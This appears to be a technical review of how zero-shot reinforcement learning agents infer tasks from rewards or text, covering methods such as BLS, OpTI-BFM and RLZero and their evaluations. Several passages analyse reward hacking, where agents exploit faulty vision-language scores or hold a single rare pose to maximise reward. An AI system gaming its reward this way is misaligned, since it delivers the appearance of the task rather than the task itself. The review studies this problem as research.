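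Demo2Reward's search also runs for many rounds, but it compares the scorer's outputs with true labels, so a proposal gains no advantage from high scores in the wrong states. The same search could use labelled frames from an inference dataset to correct the errors that matter to a zero-shot agent before the agent computes a task vector. If the search instead kept the instruction that led to the highest-scoring behaviour, it would bring back the feedback loop.

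None of these studies compared ordinary training with a single pass using the same scorer and task, so how much of the damage comes from repeated optimisation is unknown. Parac and colleagues come closest, having trained agents both on stored data and live in the same grid world. In the live version, a small network trained on the model's labels supplied the rewards, and agents did as well as with true labels. But that network was almost perfectly accurate, so it left the agents very little to exploit.

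## Tests of reward inference when the reward is exact

Benchmarks for zero-shot agents include reward functions, so experimenters can compute the exact reward of every stored state instead of using a model to estimate it. The scorer's error is then zero, and any shortfall in performance comes from the reconstructed reward or the pretrained policy. None of these experiments gave an agent faulty scores, so how each remedy would perform with a faulty scorer can only be inferred from how the remedy works.

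### How much a humanoid loses with a correct reward

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on 45 reward functions for a simulated humanoid. For comparison, they trained a separate policy for each reward with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and took the best of five runs. On average, Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as the TD3 policies. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, earned 72%.

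Despite Meta Motivo's lower return, fifty people who compared clips of it and TD3 judged that the two agents solved the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not measure whether the movement looks human, but Meta Motivo's pretraining keeps it close to recorded human motion. A pretrained agent can therefore make up for an incomplete reward, at least when the reward omits natural movement. However, Meta Motivo performs poorly on tasks that are very different from the recorded motions, including movements on the ground.

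Part of the lost return comes from the task vector. Tu and colleagues computed task vectors in several ways for five published versions of the same type of agent, using exact rewards for 50,000 stored states. The table gives the average return as a share of an expert's.

| How they computed the task vector | Share of expert return |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.496 |
| Average of backward features, weighted by $\hat r\,e^{10\hat r}$ | 0.613 |
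| Plain average over the best 5% of states | 0.614 |
| BLS, starting from least squares | 0.648 |
| BLS, starting from the weighted average | 0.700 |

The policies were the same in every row. The weighted average is Tirinzoni and colleagues' formula, and its result of 0.613 matches the 61% they reported. BLS, which Tu and colleagues propose, recovered 0.087 of the 0.387 shortfall, so task inference caused at least a fifth of it. The plain average did as well as the weighted one, although it ignores the size of the rewards. A scorer might therefore only need to pick out roughly the right 5% of states.

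For target poses, the method of computing the task vector made an even bigger difference. When Tu and colleagues expressed each of 50 poses as a reward for being close to it, task vectors computed by least squares succeeded 14% of the time. Using the backward features of the target pose directly as the task vector raised success to 50%. A vision-language model could supply the target pose by choosing the stored picture that best matches the instruction, but a single false positive would then determine the whole behaviour.

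### Why least squares neglects rare states

Least squares minimises the average squared error, so common states outweigh rare ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. An error of 0.1 on each of the 9,900 ordinary states adds 99 to the total squared error. Predicting 0 for all 100 goal states adds only slightly more, 100, even though it removes the task from the inferred reward.

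If the features cannot express the reward exactly, some low-reward states may rank above the goal states. Tu and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the two groups apart.

Their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), works as follows:

1. Divide the stored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. When only reaching a goal earns the full reward, $G$ contains the states with that reward. When rewards vary smoothly, $G$ contains the top 5%.
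2. Compute the least-squares task vector $z_0$ as the starting point.
3. Adjust $z$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\varphi(s)^\top z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\varphi(s)^\top z}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\big[(\varphi(s)^\top z-\varphi(s)^\top z_0)^2\big].$$

4. Rescale $z$ to length 1 after each step, and stop after 500 steps.

The first term mainly raises the lowest reconstructed rewards in $G$, because its exponentials are largest for those states. The second term mainly lowers the highest reconstructed rewards in $N$. The third penalises departures from the least-squares reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In the first two terms, the implementation also divides the reconstructed rewards by their standard deviation under $z_0$. The 500 steps take at most one to two seconds on a single graphics card and use no new rewards or experience.

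### What BLS gains

The main test used OGBench, a benchmark with five maze tasks for a four-legged robot and four object-handling tasks. Each method received exact rewards for 10,000 stored transitions. The table shows average success rates (%) for five kinds of learned features, with agents observing either numerical states or camera images.

| Features | States, least squares | States, BLS | Images, least squares | Images, BLS |
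|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. Success at moving a single cube rose from 20.3% to 55.9% with TD-JEPA features but fell from 19.5% to 13.3% with ICVF features. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

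BLS also doesn't always come close to the best available task vector. On a task that combines several objects, forward-backward features gave 7.6% with least squares and 9.6% with BLS. ZOL, a task inference method that reweights the stored states to resemble those the policy would visit, reached 33.5% with the same features. But ZOL's average over all nine tasks was slightly below that of least squares.

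Tu and colleagues also trained agents that received the goal explicitly, both in training and at test time. With HILP features, these agents succeeded 37.7% of the time. The zero-shot agent succeeded 39.1% of the time with BLS and 31.1% with least squares, so better task inference was enough to close the gap on average. The agents with explicit goals were still better at some object-handling tasks.

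When rewards varied smoothly, the gains were smaller but more consistent. Average return on 20 simulated control tasks rose from 563 to 619, with improvement on 18 of them. In a test with TD-JEPA features, the choice of the top 5% hardly mattered, since any cutoff from the top 3% to the top 50% gave a clear average gain. The best $\lambda$ depended on the reward, with a small value working better for rare rewards and a large one for smooth rewards. A user who has only a written instruction cannot tune $\lambda$ by checking the true return.

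The clearest failure of least squares came when Tu and colleagues increased the number of HILP features in one maze while keeping the number of reward samples fixed:

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares (%) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Success with BLS (%) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

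The policies for 500 features must have been good, because BLS reached 79.6% success with them. Least squares selected the wrong ones even though every reward was correct. More features allow a closer fit to the sample, but that doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, and when the sample contains few goal states, the regression may fit their accidental details. A faulty scorer would probably make this worse, because a fit with 500 features retains ten times as much of the mean squared random scoring error as a fit with 50.

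### BLS with a faulty scorer

BLS depends on the division into $G$ and $N$, which scoring errors directly affect. The scorer in the earlier example gives kneeling scores that are 0.02 higher on average than those for other poses, with a random error of about 0.05. If 100 of 10,000 states show kneeling, the 500 states with the highest scores will include only about 11 of them. The other 489 or so are included because their random errors were high. Least squares can still find the difference of 0.02, but BLS would try to raise all 500 states above the rest.

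The first term of the BLS loss causes a second problem because it gives the most weight to positives with low reconstructed rewards. In the earlier example of 100 kneeling states and 99 scattered false positives, least squares leaves the false positives with low reconstructed rewards. If these are five standard deviations below those of the kneeling states, each false positive has $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a kneeling state, and together the false positives have more than 99% of the weight in that term. The first steps would therefore mostly raise the reward for ordinary poses. Any kneeling states that the scorer missed would be in $N$, and the loss would mainly push their rewards down because their reconstructed rewards are high.

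The third term limits the damage. For smooth rewards, Tu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the task vector turned only about 18 degrees from its starting point. For rare rewards they let it turn further, and there BLS could make scattered errors harmful when they would otherwise be harmless. If the false positives all show crouching, least squares already raises the reward for crouching, and BLS would probably raise it further.

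A developer could reduce both problems by checking $G$ before running BLS. With 10,000 stored states, $G$ contains 500 pictures in the smooth case, few enough for a person or a slower, more accurate scorer to review. This would remove false positives but would not find kneeling states that the first scorer missed.

### Policies that overestimate unfamiliar actions

Even a perfect task vector is of little use if the pretrained policy is poor. Jeen traced one cause of poor policies to the training of forward-backward agents on stored data. The algorithm estimates an action's value on the assumption that the agent will follow its current policy in the next state. If the data does not contain the action the policy chooses there, nothing corrects an overestimate of that action's value. The policy then favors the action because of the error, and training spreads the error to earlier states.

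In a simple maze, the agents' estimated values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, while the rewards they earned stayed low. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data. The remaining moves were enough to reach two goals, but the standard agent reached neither because it overestimated the value of moves it had never observed.

The remedy adds a penalty during pretraining that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, for all task vectors at once. With the penalty, the agent reached both goals. On datasets of 100,000 transitions from four simulated environments, the penalty raised the average score from 99 to 148, about 20% higher than a similar algorithm trained on each task's rewards separately. On the full datasets, it raised the average only from 256 to 267, so overestimation is mostly a problem with small or narrow datasets.

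The penalty doesn't change the task vector, so an agent with a faulty scorer would still pursue the wrong task, though it might do so more safely. An agent that overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions tends to reach states outside the data, where the reconstructed reward is pure extrapolation. Keeping to familiar actions should keep the agent closer to states that the scorer has rated.

### Practising more useful tasks

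Zero-shot agents usually practise on task vectors drawn at random from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these practice tasks teach the agent very little. Write $\psi^\pi$ for the expected discounted features of a policy, starting from the usual initial states. Its return on task $z$ is $z^\top\psi^\pi$, and for a fixed task the variance of this return across policies is $z^\top\Sigma z$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\psi^\pi$. Averaged over random directions $z$ of length 1, the variance becomes

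$$\mathbb E_z[z^\top\Sigma z]=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ measures how much achievable behaviours differ in total. It stays bounded if the features are bounded, so the typical difference in return between good and bad behaviour shrinks as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. This would not matter in an exact calculation, where only the order of the returns counts, but in practice the differences become smaller than the training noise.

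Their method bases practice tasks on recorded behaviour instead. It picks random stretches of the recordings, adds up the discounted features along each one and scales each sum to length 1. It then fits a probability distribution to these vectors and draws the practice tasks from it, leaving the rest of training unchanged.

At test time, each agent received exact rewards for 5,120 random states. Across three simulated bodies and several kinds of features, the new practice tasks improved the average result by 20%. They helped in 13 of 15 comparisons and made little difference in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 features, the standard agents for two of the bodies failed almost completely, while those trained on the new practice tasks remained fairly stable. Mixing random tasks back in usually worsened the results.

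Bendib and colleagues changed only the pretraining and kept the same regression, while Tu and colleagues changed only the task inference. Each change prevented a collapse with many features. Having many features can therefore harm either the policies or the choice between them, and we can't tell which from a low return alone.

If the scorer is faulty, the new practice tasks could help or harm. If its errors produced a task vector unlike any recorded behaviour, the agent would have had little practice for it and might carry out the mistaken task badly. But crouching and kneeling probably both occur in the recordings, so if the scorer rewarded crouching when the instruction was to kneel, the practice would make the agent better at crouching.

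### Corrections that use new experience

Other methods correct the task vector using the rewards the agent receives as it acts. ReLA and LoLA, which Harshit Sikchi and colleagues introduced in 2025, do this without changing the pretrained policies. ReLA trains a small additional network to estimate the value that the span of the features does not capture, and uses that estimate to adjust the task vector. LoLA tries out task vectors sampled from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those with better results.

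Tu and colleagues tested ReLA and LoLA with rewards from 20 new episodes per task. Averaged over all five kinds of features on OGBench, ReLA succeeded 20.8% of the time and LoLA 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares without new experience and 35.1% for BLS. Results varied by task, and with forward-backward features LoLA did slightly better than least squares. The benchmark probably suits ReLA and LoLA badly, because an agent that rarely reaches the goal learns little from 20 attempts.

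Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, introduced OpTI-BFM, which needs no stored reward labels. After every step, it fits a task vector $\hat z$ to all the rewards observed so far and computes which other vectors are still plausible. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\psi(s,z)^\top\hat z+\beta\,\|\psi(s,z)\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

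The first part is the estimated return. The second part is larger for policies that lead to features the agent has rarely observed. The matrix $V$ records these observations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method favours such policies. The agent therefore tries policies that might be good, and concentrates on the best ones as the uncertainty falls.

After five episodes (5,000 steps) in a test on 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, OpTI-BFM matched least squares with 50,000 exact labels. LoLA, which started from an arbitrary task vector in this test, improved more slowly.

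| Method | Reward labels per task | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | 10,000 stored states, or 50,000 for the humanoid | Task vector |
| Behavioural task sampling | 5,120 stored states | Practice tasks in pretraining |
| ReLA and LoLA | Rewards from 20 new episodes | Task vector |
| OpTI-BFM | One at every step, about 5,000 in total | Task vector |

Using fewer labels would help when the vision-language scorer is slow, although scoring 5,000 steps at two seconds per picture would still take nearly three hours. New experience could also correct errors caused by gaps in the inference dataset. For example, an agent that falls because the dataset contained no fallen robots will receive low scores and change its task vector.

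However, these methods bring back the feedback loop between behaviour and scores. OpTI-BFM also tries policies because their results are uncertain, so it may find overrated poses sooner. The search is much narrower than ordinary training because it covers only pretrained policies.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total loss over $n$ episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt n$, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The proof covers a simplified version of the method that changes its task vector only between episodes. It assumes perfectly trained successor features, and rewards that are a weighted sum of the features plus zero-mean random noise. If a scorer consistently labels crouching as kneeling, its scores violate the assumption about rewards when measured against the intended reward. But if the features can represent the mistaken reward, the scores still satisfy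 the assumption for that reward. The guarantee then applies to the wrong task, and the method's uncertainty shrinks around the wrong task vector.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

No method of task inference can represent a difference that the features omit. BFM-Zero, a pretrained controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, computes its backward features from the robot's body alone. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood et al., 2026) points out that rewards therefore cannot direct it to tasks defined by objects and contacts, such as opening a door while carrying a cube.

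To understand what happens to such a reward, write $x$ for the state of the body and $o$ for the state of the objects. The task vector depends on the reward only through

$$\mathbb E[\varphi(x)\,r(x,o)]=\mathbb E\big[\varphi(x)\,\mathbb E[r(x,o)\mid x]\big].$$

Only the average reward for each body pose remains. If the inference dataset includes doors, a reward for an open door becomes a reward for poses that often occur near open doors. The agent may stretch out an arm as if pushing, whether or not a door is there. BFM-Zero's training included no objects, so the reward for an open door would be zero in all of its stored states, and the task vector would also be zero.

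The policies can do much more than rewards can elicit. Swaminathan and colleagues left BFM-Zero unchanged and searched for sequences of task vectors in simulation. They scored each stage of a task by a physical result, such as how far the robot had lifted the cube. Their method, Latent Jacobian Steer, generates small changes to the joint commands and calculates which changes to the task vector would approximately produce them. It simulates 1,024 candidates for each decision and continues with the best.

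In ten runs per task, the method opened the door with the cube every time, lifted a shutter and walked through it seven times, and crossed a hurdle three times. When the researchers allowed retries and varied the simulated physics, it completed all 30 runs. The same optimiser applied directly to the task vector completed 22. The frozen controller could therefore carry out all three tasks when given the right sequence of task vectors, even though no reward could supply that sequence.

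This method searches for behavior that scores well, so it could exploit a faulty score. Swaminathan and colleagues watched trial runs and revised any score that allowed unintended solutions, which took up to five hours per task. One comparison suggests that staying within the pretrained policies gives some protection. A search over the joint commands themselves made the robot crawl under the shutter on its torso, and the robot never stood up again. With the same scores, Latent Jacobian Steer usually got it through on its feet. This is only one example, and the researchers had already revised the scores by hand.

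Cameras on the robot do not help with rewards about objects unless the features also include what the cameras show. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid controller whose policy receives depth images of the ground ahead, so the robot can adjust its steps to the terrain. The backward features depend only on the body, so that an instruction such as raising an arm gives the same task vector on stairs as on flat ground. The images therefore change how the robot carries out a task but not which tasks a reward can specify, and the features still cannot represent a reward about a door or a cube. Wang and colleagues added separate commands for direction and speed that bypass reward inference, because the task vector alone let the robot drift or step in place before obstacles. The features would have to include objects, as in the humanoid agent that Xu and colleagues extended.

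The same limitation can filter out scoring errors. If a scorer gives higher scores on stairs than on flat ground, whatever the robot is doing, P-BFM's features cannot represent that preference, and it largely averages out. Meta Motivo's inputs describe the body relative to its own position and heading, so its features cannot represent the robot's location in the room or the direction it faces. A scorer that gives higher scores to robots near the centre of the picture should therefore do little harm, as long as all poses occur equally often there. For the same reason, no reward can make Meta Motivo walk to the centre of the room.

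## Trials of complete systems that turn text into zero-shot behaviour

RLZero, which Sikchi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, is a complete system that turns a written instruction into a zero-shot agent's behaviour. One model generates a short video of the behaviour, a second model finds the stored states that look most like the video, and a pretrained forward-backward agent imitates those states. No scorer rates the stored states against the instruction.

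### Video, matching states, task vector

The video generator comes from *GenRL* (2024), which connects a video-language model to a world model, a network that has learned how the simulated scene changes over time. Given an instruction such as "do lunges", the generator produces 32 frames in the style of the simulator. It is trained only on stored frames, without captions. The generated frames don't have to obey the simulator's physics, so the body in the video may move in ways that no policy could reproduce.

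The second step replaces the generated frames with real ones. SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, turns each frame into an embedding. For every short run of generated frames $i$, the system searches the stored dataset $\mathcal D$ for the run of frames $o$ with the most similar embedding:

$$o^*_t=\arg\max_{o\in\mathcal D}\;\cos\big(\mathcal E(i_{t-k+1:t}),\,\mathcal E(o)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the image encoder and $k$ is usually 3 or 5. Using several frames in a row captures velocity. The dataset contains the joint positions and velocities for every image, so each match gives a complete state $s^*_t$.

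The task vector is then the average of the backward features of the $T$ matched states:

$$z=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}B(s^*_t)$$

With a single frame, this is the usual way of giving a forward-backward agent a target pose.

The stored data came mostly from an exploration algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states. The dataset held 5 million transitions for each of three simulated bodies and 10 million for Stickman, a two-dimensional humanoid. Exploration alone produced few meaningful behaviours for Stickman, so Sikchi and colleagues added 2 million transitions from agents trained on rewards for running and standing. The Stickman results therefore depend partly on a small amount of task-specific data.

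### The reward behind the imitation

The averaging formula comes from a reward. Write $\rho^E$ for the distribution of the matched states, $\rho$ for that of the stored data, and $\rho^\pi$ for the share of time a policy spends in each state. Perfect imitation would make $\rho^\pi$ equal to $\rho^E$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. It splits into two terms:

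$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^E)=-\,\mathbb E_{\rho^\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho^E}{\rho}\Big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $\log(\rho^E/\rho)$, which is high in states that are more common among the matches than in the stored data. The second term penalises a policy for departing from the stored data. Sikchi and colleagues drop the second term because, they argue, an agent trained on this data can only produce behaviour that the data supports.

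They also replace the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio itself, because estimating the logarithm would mean training a classifier for every instruction. With the reward $\rho^E/\rho$, the unknown density $\rho$ cancels:

$$z=\mathbb E_{\rho}\Big[\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho(s)}B(s)\Big]=\mathbb E_{\rho^E}[B(s)]$$

The version with a classifier did about as well, winning 82.4% of its comparisons against 83.2% for the shortcut.

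RLZero therefore does have a scored reward. The video generator and SigLIP together determine this reward, and the agent reconstructs it from its own features, as it does any other reward.

Dropping the second term changes what an ideal agent would do. If the matches fall equally on two poses, one making up 10% of the stored data and the other 40%, the ratios of match share to data share are 5 and 1.25. Perfect imitation would divide the time equally between the poses, but an agent that maximised the ratio would stay in the rarer pose whenever it could. Taking logarithms doesn't help, since the rarer pose still has the higher reward. For lunges, the exact solution might be to hold one low position. The problem may be milder in practice, because real agents have limited features that blur neighbouring states, and RLZero did produce moving behaviours such as running.

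### Results on 25 instructions

The main trial used 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, such as "crawl like a worm" for the two-legged Walker and "handstand" for the Quadruped, with five training runs per instruction. For each run, GPT-4o received frames from two videos, one from the method being tested and one from a baseline, and chose the video that matched the instruction better. The baseline was always a policy trained with TD3 on SigLIP's image-text scores. A method's win rate is the share of these 125 comparisons in which GPT-4o chose its video.

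The table gives two more measures. The imitation return adds up $\rho^E/\rho$ along the agent's path, so it is high when the agent spends its time in the matched states. The similarity is the cosine between embeddings of the agent's video and the instruction, both computed with the video-language model InternVideo2. IQL is another algorithm for learning from stored data.

| Method | Win rate | Imitation return | Similarity |
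|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, image-text scores (baseline) | – | 115 | 0.908 |
| IQL, image-text scores | 51.2% | 149 | 0.926 |
| TD3, video-text scores | 40.0% | 88 | 0.927 |
| IQL, video-text scores | 44.8% | 119 | 0.936 |
| GenRL | 76.8% | 246 | – |
| RLZero | 83.2% | 295 | 0.933 |

RLZero took about 25 seconds to produce a policy for a new instruction, most of it spent searching for matching frames. GenRL, the closest competitor, trained for 3 to 5 hours per instruction on one graphics card. The 25 seconds exclude RLZero's pretraining, which is needed only once per body.

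RLZero won 104 of 125 pairs and GenRL won 96, a difference that could easily be chance. RLZero's lead over the agents trained on image-text or video-text scores is much too large to be chance. A win only means that the behaviour looked better than the baseline's, and both may have been poor, so the win rate doesn't measure how often an agent succeeded.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested RLZero without the generator, using 17 existing clips, some from YouTube and some made with other AI tools. They compared it with SMODICE, an imitation method that trains a new policy for each clip. RLZero won 80% of the comparisons for Stickman and all 35 for a three-dimensional humanoid, where it used Meta Motivo as the pretrained agent. On the humanoid, SMODICE's imitation returns ranged from nearly 0 to 58, while RLZero's were about 200 on every clip. Because SMODICE mostly failed, the perfect win rate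 is weak evidence of the quality of RLZero's movements.

### What the comparisons hold constant

The experiment didn't test whether image-text scores work badly with zero-shot agents. The agents trained on scores learned a separate policy for each instruction, over many updates, and none used a zero-shot agent's closed-form task inference. RLZero differs from them both in how it interprets the text and in how it obtains a policy, so the large gap between RLZero and these agents can't be attributed to either difference alone.

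TD3 and IQL learned from the same image-text scores, and IQL did better in 64 of 125 pairs, about half. The choice between these two learners therefore made little difference on average.

RLZero and GenRL use the same video generator, but GenRL trains a policy inside its world model to follow the generated video, while RLZero looks up real states and uses a frozen agent. RLZero did not do clearly worse than GenRL, as it should have if the frozen agent had lost much of what the video specified. On these instructions, the second approximation, the frozen agent's, therefore seems to have lost little, at least compared with training a policy for each task. The comparison isn't exact, because GenRL doesn't match its frames to stored ones.

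Changing only the pretrained agent had a larger effect. The win rate on the 19 instructions for Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah was 84.2% with forward-backward representations and 71.6% with proto successor measures, another way to pretrain a zero-shot agent. Wins on "Run like a human" dropped from five to two. Both versions used the same video generator and matching method, so the difference must come from the agent's features or its policies.

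The direct test of how these errors compound would be to have a zero-shot agent compute $z$ from image-text scores. No published study appears to have done this. It would take little extra computation, since RLZero already stores a SigLIP embedding for every frame, and scoring a frame against a sentence would take one more dot product.

The closest studies use a vision-language model to derive rewards for stored data, but then train a policy on those rewards instead of giving them to a zero-shot agent. In RG-VLM, Lee and colleagues had the model score stored recordings. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) instead draws random pairs of stored images, asks the model to describe how well each achieves the task, and extracts a preference from the answer. A reward model learns from these preferences and labels every stored transition, and IQL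 trains a policy on the labels. Because the reward model outputs a number for each transition, a zero-shot agent could use its labels for task inference almost unchanged.

### Leaving out the video

Sikchi and colleagues also tested a more direct way to turn text into a task vector, and this version comes closest to the missing experiment. They ran the pretrained agent with random task vectors, cut the resulting videos into eight-frame clips, and embedded each clip with InternVideo2. They then trained a small network to predict a clip's task vector from its embedding. At test time, the system embeds the instruction, adjusts the embedding to resemble a video embedding, and passes it to the network.

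The network learns to predict the imitation vector, which is the average of $B$ over the clip's states, rather than the random task vector that produced the clip. Different task vectors can lead to the same behaviour, so the same embedding would have several correct task vectors. The imitation vector is the same for every clip that shows the same states.

On the seven Walker instructions, this version won 65.7% of its comparisons with the TD3 baseline, while the full system won 91.4%. The loss was uneven:

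| Walker instruction | Full RLZero | Without generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Do lunges | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Cartwheel | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Walk like a human | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Strut like a horse | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| Run like a human | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Crawl like a worm | 3/5 | 0/5 |

The shorter version still did well on lying down, lunges and cartwheels but poorly on running and crawling. One possible reason is that a single embedding of the whole instruction doesn't distinguish well enough between related ways of moving. Another is that the random task vectors seldom produced running or crawling, so the network had few such clips to learn from.

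Experiments with robot arms provide some evidence for the first explanation. *Text-to-3D Policy* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that differ only in a detail, such as the position a robot should reach or how far it should push an object. It tested whether instructions with similar details also had similar embeddings. The rank correlation was 0.37 for an ordinary language model and 0.59 after training that matched whole instructions with whole demonstrations. Matching individual words with short segments of movement raised the correlation to 0.72 and average success on real robots from 47.5% to 65.0%.

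Their method needs instructions paired with expert demonstrations and their rewards, and it trains its policy by imitation, so it isn't a zero-shot agent in the sense used here. But the blurring happens in the instruction's embedding, before any agent is involved, and a zero-shot agent that receives the same task vector for two instructions must behave the same way for both.

### Does imitation prevent reward hacking?

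The reward that RLZero uses can be highest for a policy that holds one pose and ignores the rest of the video, as the example with two poses shows. Sikchi and colleagues argue that vision-language rewards are open to hacking, whereas imitation has a unique solution that matches the generated behaviour. The uniqueness claim is true of the full divergence, which is zero only for perfect imitation, but not of RLZero's reward.

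RLZero lacks the feedback loop that usually produces exploits, but so would any zero-shot agent that computed its task vector from a single pass of image-text scores.

The failures that Sikchi and colleagues report are wrong selections rather than exploits, and they arise at two points.

The generator has only 43 million parameters, and its output depends heavily on how the user phrases the instruction. It sometimes produces the wrong video, as it did for "kick" with Walker, "bunny hop" with Quadruped, "frontroll" with Cheetah and "raise hands while standing in place" with Stickman. The 25-task trial included none of these four pairings of instruction and body. The researchers took the generator's abilities into account when they chose the trial's instructions, so 83.2% probably overstates how well RLZero would do on whatever a user typed. They expect larger generators to remove this limit.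 Generators have improved a great deal since, but nobody has repeated the trial with a current one.

SigLIP sometimes matches a good frame to the wrong state. It sometimes picks up background features, particularly when the video comes from outside the simulator, and sometimes mixes up body parts. Walker's head and legs differ only slightly in width, so the best match may have a leg where the head should be.

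With 32 frames, one bad match has about 3% of the weight in the task vector, so the agent can tolerate a few unrelated mistakes. But a confusion between head and legs could affect many frames in the same way, and averaging wouldn't remove that error. The agent's features describe joint positions, so they can distinguish upright from upside down.

The search for the best match picks the frame with the highest similarity among at least 5 million stored frames, which favours frames whose similarity SigLIP overestimates. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 5 million would be about five standard deviations above average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring frames resemble one another, but a score-weighted average over all frames would not have this bias. A constant offset in the similarities can distort a task vector computed from raw scores, but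 it does not change which frame ranks first.

RLZero's main safety advantage is that a person can inspect the intermediate results. Before the agent acts, the user can spot a bad video or a mismatched frame and rephrase the instruction. A user could not spot errors this way in a list of 10,000 similarity scores. The check only works if someone looks, and the tendency to stay in one pose would not show up in either the video or the matches.

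### The judge as a further proxy

The instructions in this trial have no true reward function, so the win rates depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, now an old model, as a stand-in for human opinion. Sikchi and colleagues justified using it with *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which tested how well models of that period agreed with people. The models did well when choosing between two answers but poorly when scoring answers or ranking a larger set. RLZero's evaluation used the format that worked best, a choice between two options, and randomised the order of the two videos.

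Sikchi and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with people on at most 79.3% of pairs. If it agreed at that rate here and erred equally in both directions, even a method that people always preferred would win only 79.3% of the time on average. RLZero won 83.2%. The difference could be chance, GPT-4o may be more reliable on these videos, or its errors may have favoured RLZero. Random errors would push every win rate towards 50% and hide real differences, so only systematic errors could create a false lead. Checking for them would require human ratings of the same pairs.

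The researchers also gave GPT-4o only every eighth frame of each episode, up to the first 64 sampled frames, which left out roughly the second half of the 1,000 steps. An agent that knelt at first and fell over in the second half would not be penalised for the fall. GPT-4o had to choose A or B and could not reject both.

The imitation return is a second check, but RLZero's task vector comes from that very reward, and the return doesn't depend on whether the video was right. The two measures sometimes disagree sharply:

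- For "lie still" on Quadruped, RLZero had an imitation return of 100 and the baseline 10, yet GPT-4o preferred the baseline in three of five pairs. The agent imitated its matched states fairly well, so the fault probably lies in the video, the matching or the judge.
- For "lunges" on Stickman, the baseline had the higher return, 250 against 191, but lost all five pairs. An agent that held one low pose would produce this pattern, because the return rewards time in rare matched states whether or not the agent moves.

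Such disagreements help locate errors. A low return suggests the agent is at fault, whereas a high return with a poor rating from the judge suggests an error in the earlier steps or in the judge.

The third measure, similarity between video and instruction, was unreliable. Sikchi and colleagues found that it was often higher for behaviour that differed a lot from the instruction. They suggest that eight-frame clips may be too short for the model, or that its text and video embeddings are poorly aligned.

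The agents trained with IQL on video-text scores had the highest average similarity, 0.936, but lost more than half of their comparisons with the baseline. For "stand in place like a dog" on Cheetah, their similarity was 0.98 and the baseline's was 0.88, but GPT-4o preferred the baseline in all five pairs. InternVideo2 produced both the similarity and the scores used to train these agents, so the similarity is nearly the same quantity as their reward. Higher reward with worse behaviour suggests that the agents exploited errors in the reward, even though they learned only from stored data.

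However, the scores may contain too little information. The average similarities of all the methods lie between 0.908 and 0.936, a range of less than 0.03. If the scores of individual stored states follow the same pattern, a zero-shot agent that used them would receive rewards with a constant offset of about 0.9, some thirty times as large as the useful signal.

### Choosing task vectors without scores

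Another way to avoid faulty reward scores is to learn directly which task vectors belong to which descriptions. *Plan, Don't Pose* (Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) does this with Text2BFM, which controls a frozen humanoid agent of the Meta Motivo type. Text2BFM produces a sequence of task vectors rather than a single one, so it can follow instructions with several parts, such as "walk forward, turn, then wave".

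Training starts from recorded human motions with written descriptions. The method has three stages:

1. For each moment of a recording, it averages the backward features of the next few states and rescales the result. This gives the task vector that the agent should follow at that moment.
2. A network compresses the sequence of task vectors to an eighth of its length and learns to restore it. At the same time, a contrastive objective pulls each compressed sequence towards its own description and away from others.
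3. A second network learns to generate compressed sequences from text, starting from random noise.

For a new instruction, the system generates a compressed sequence, restores the task vectors from it and runs the frozen agent. It never assigns a reward to a state. Training the networks took 45 hours on one graphics card, but following a new instruction requires no further training.

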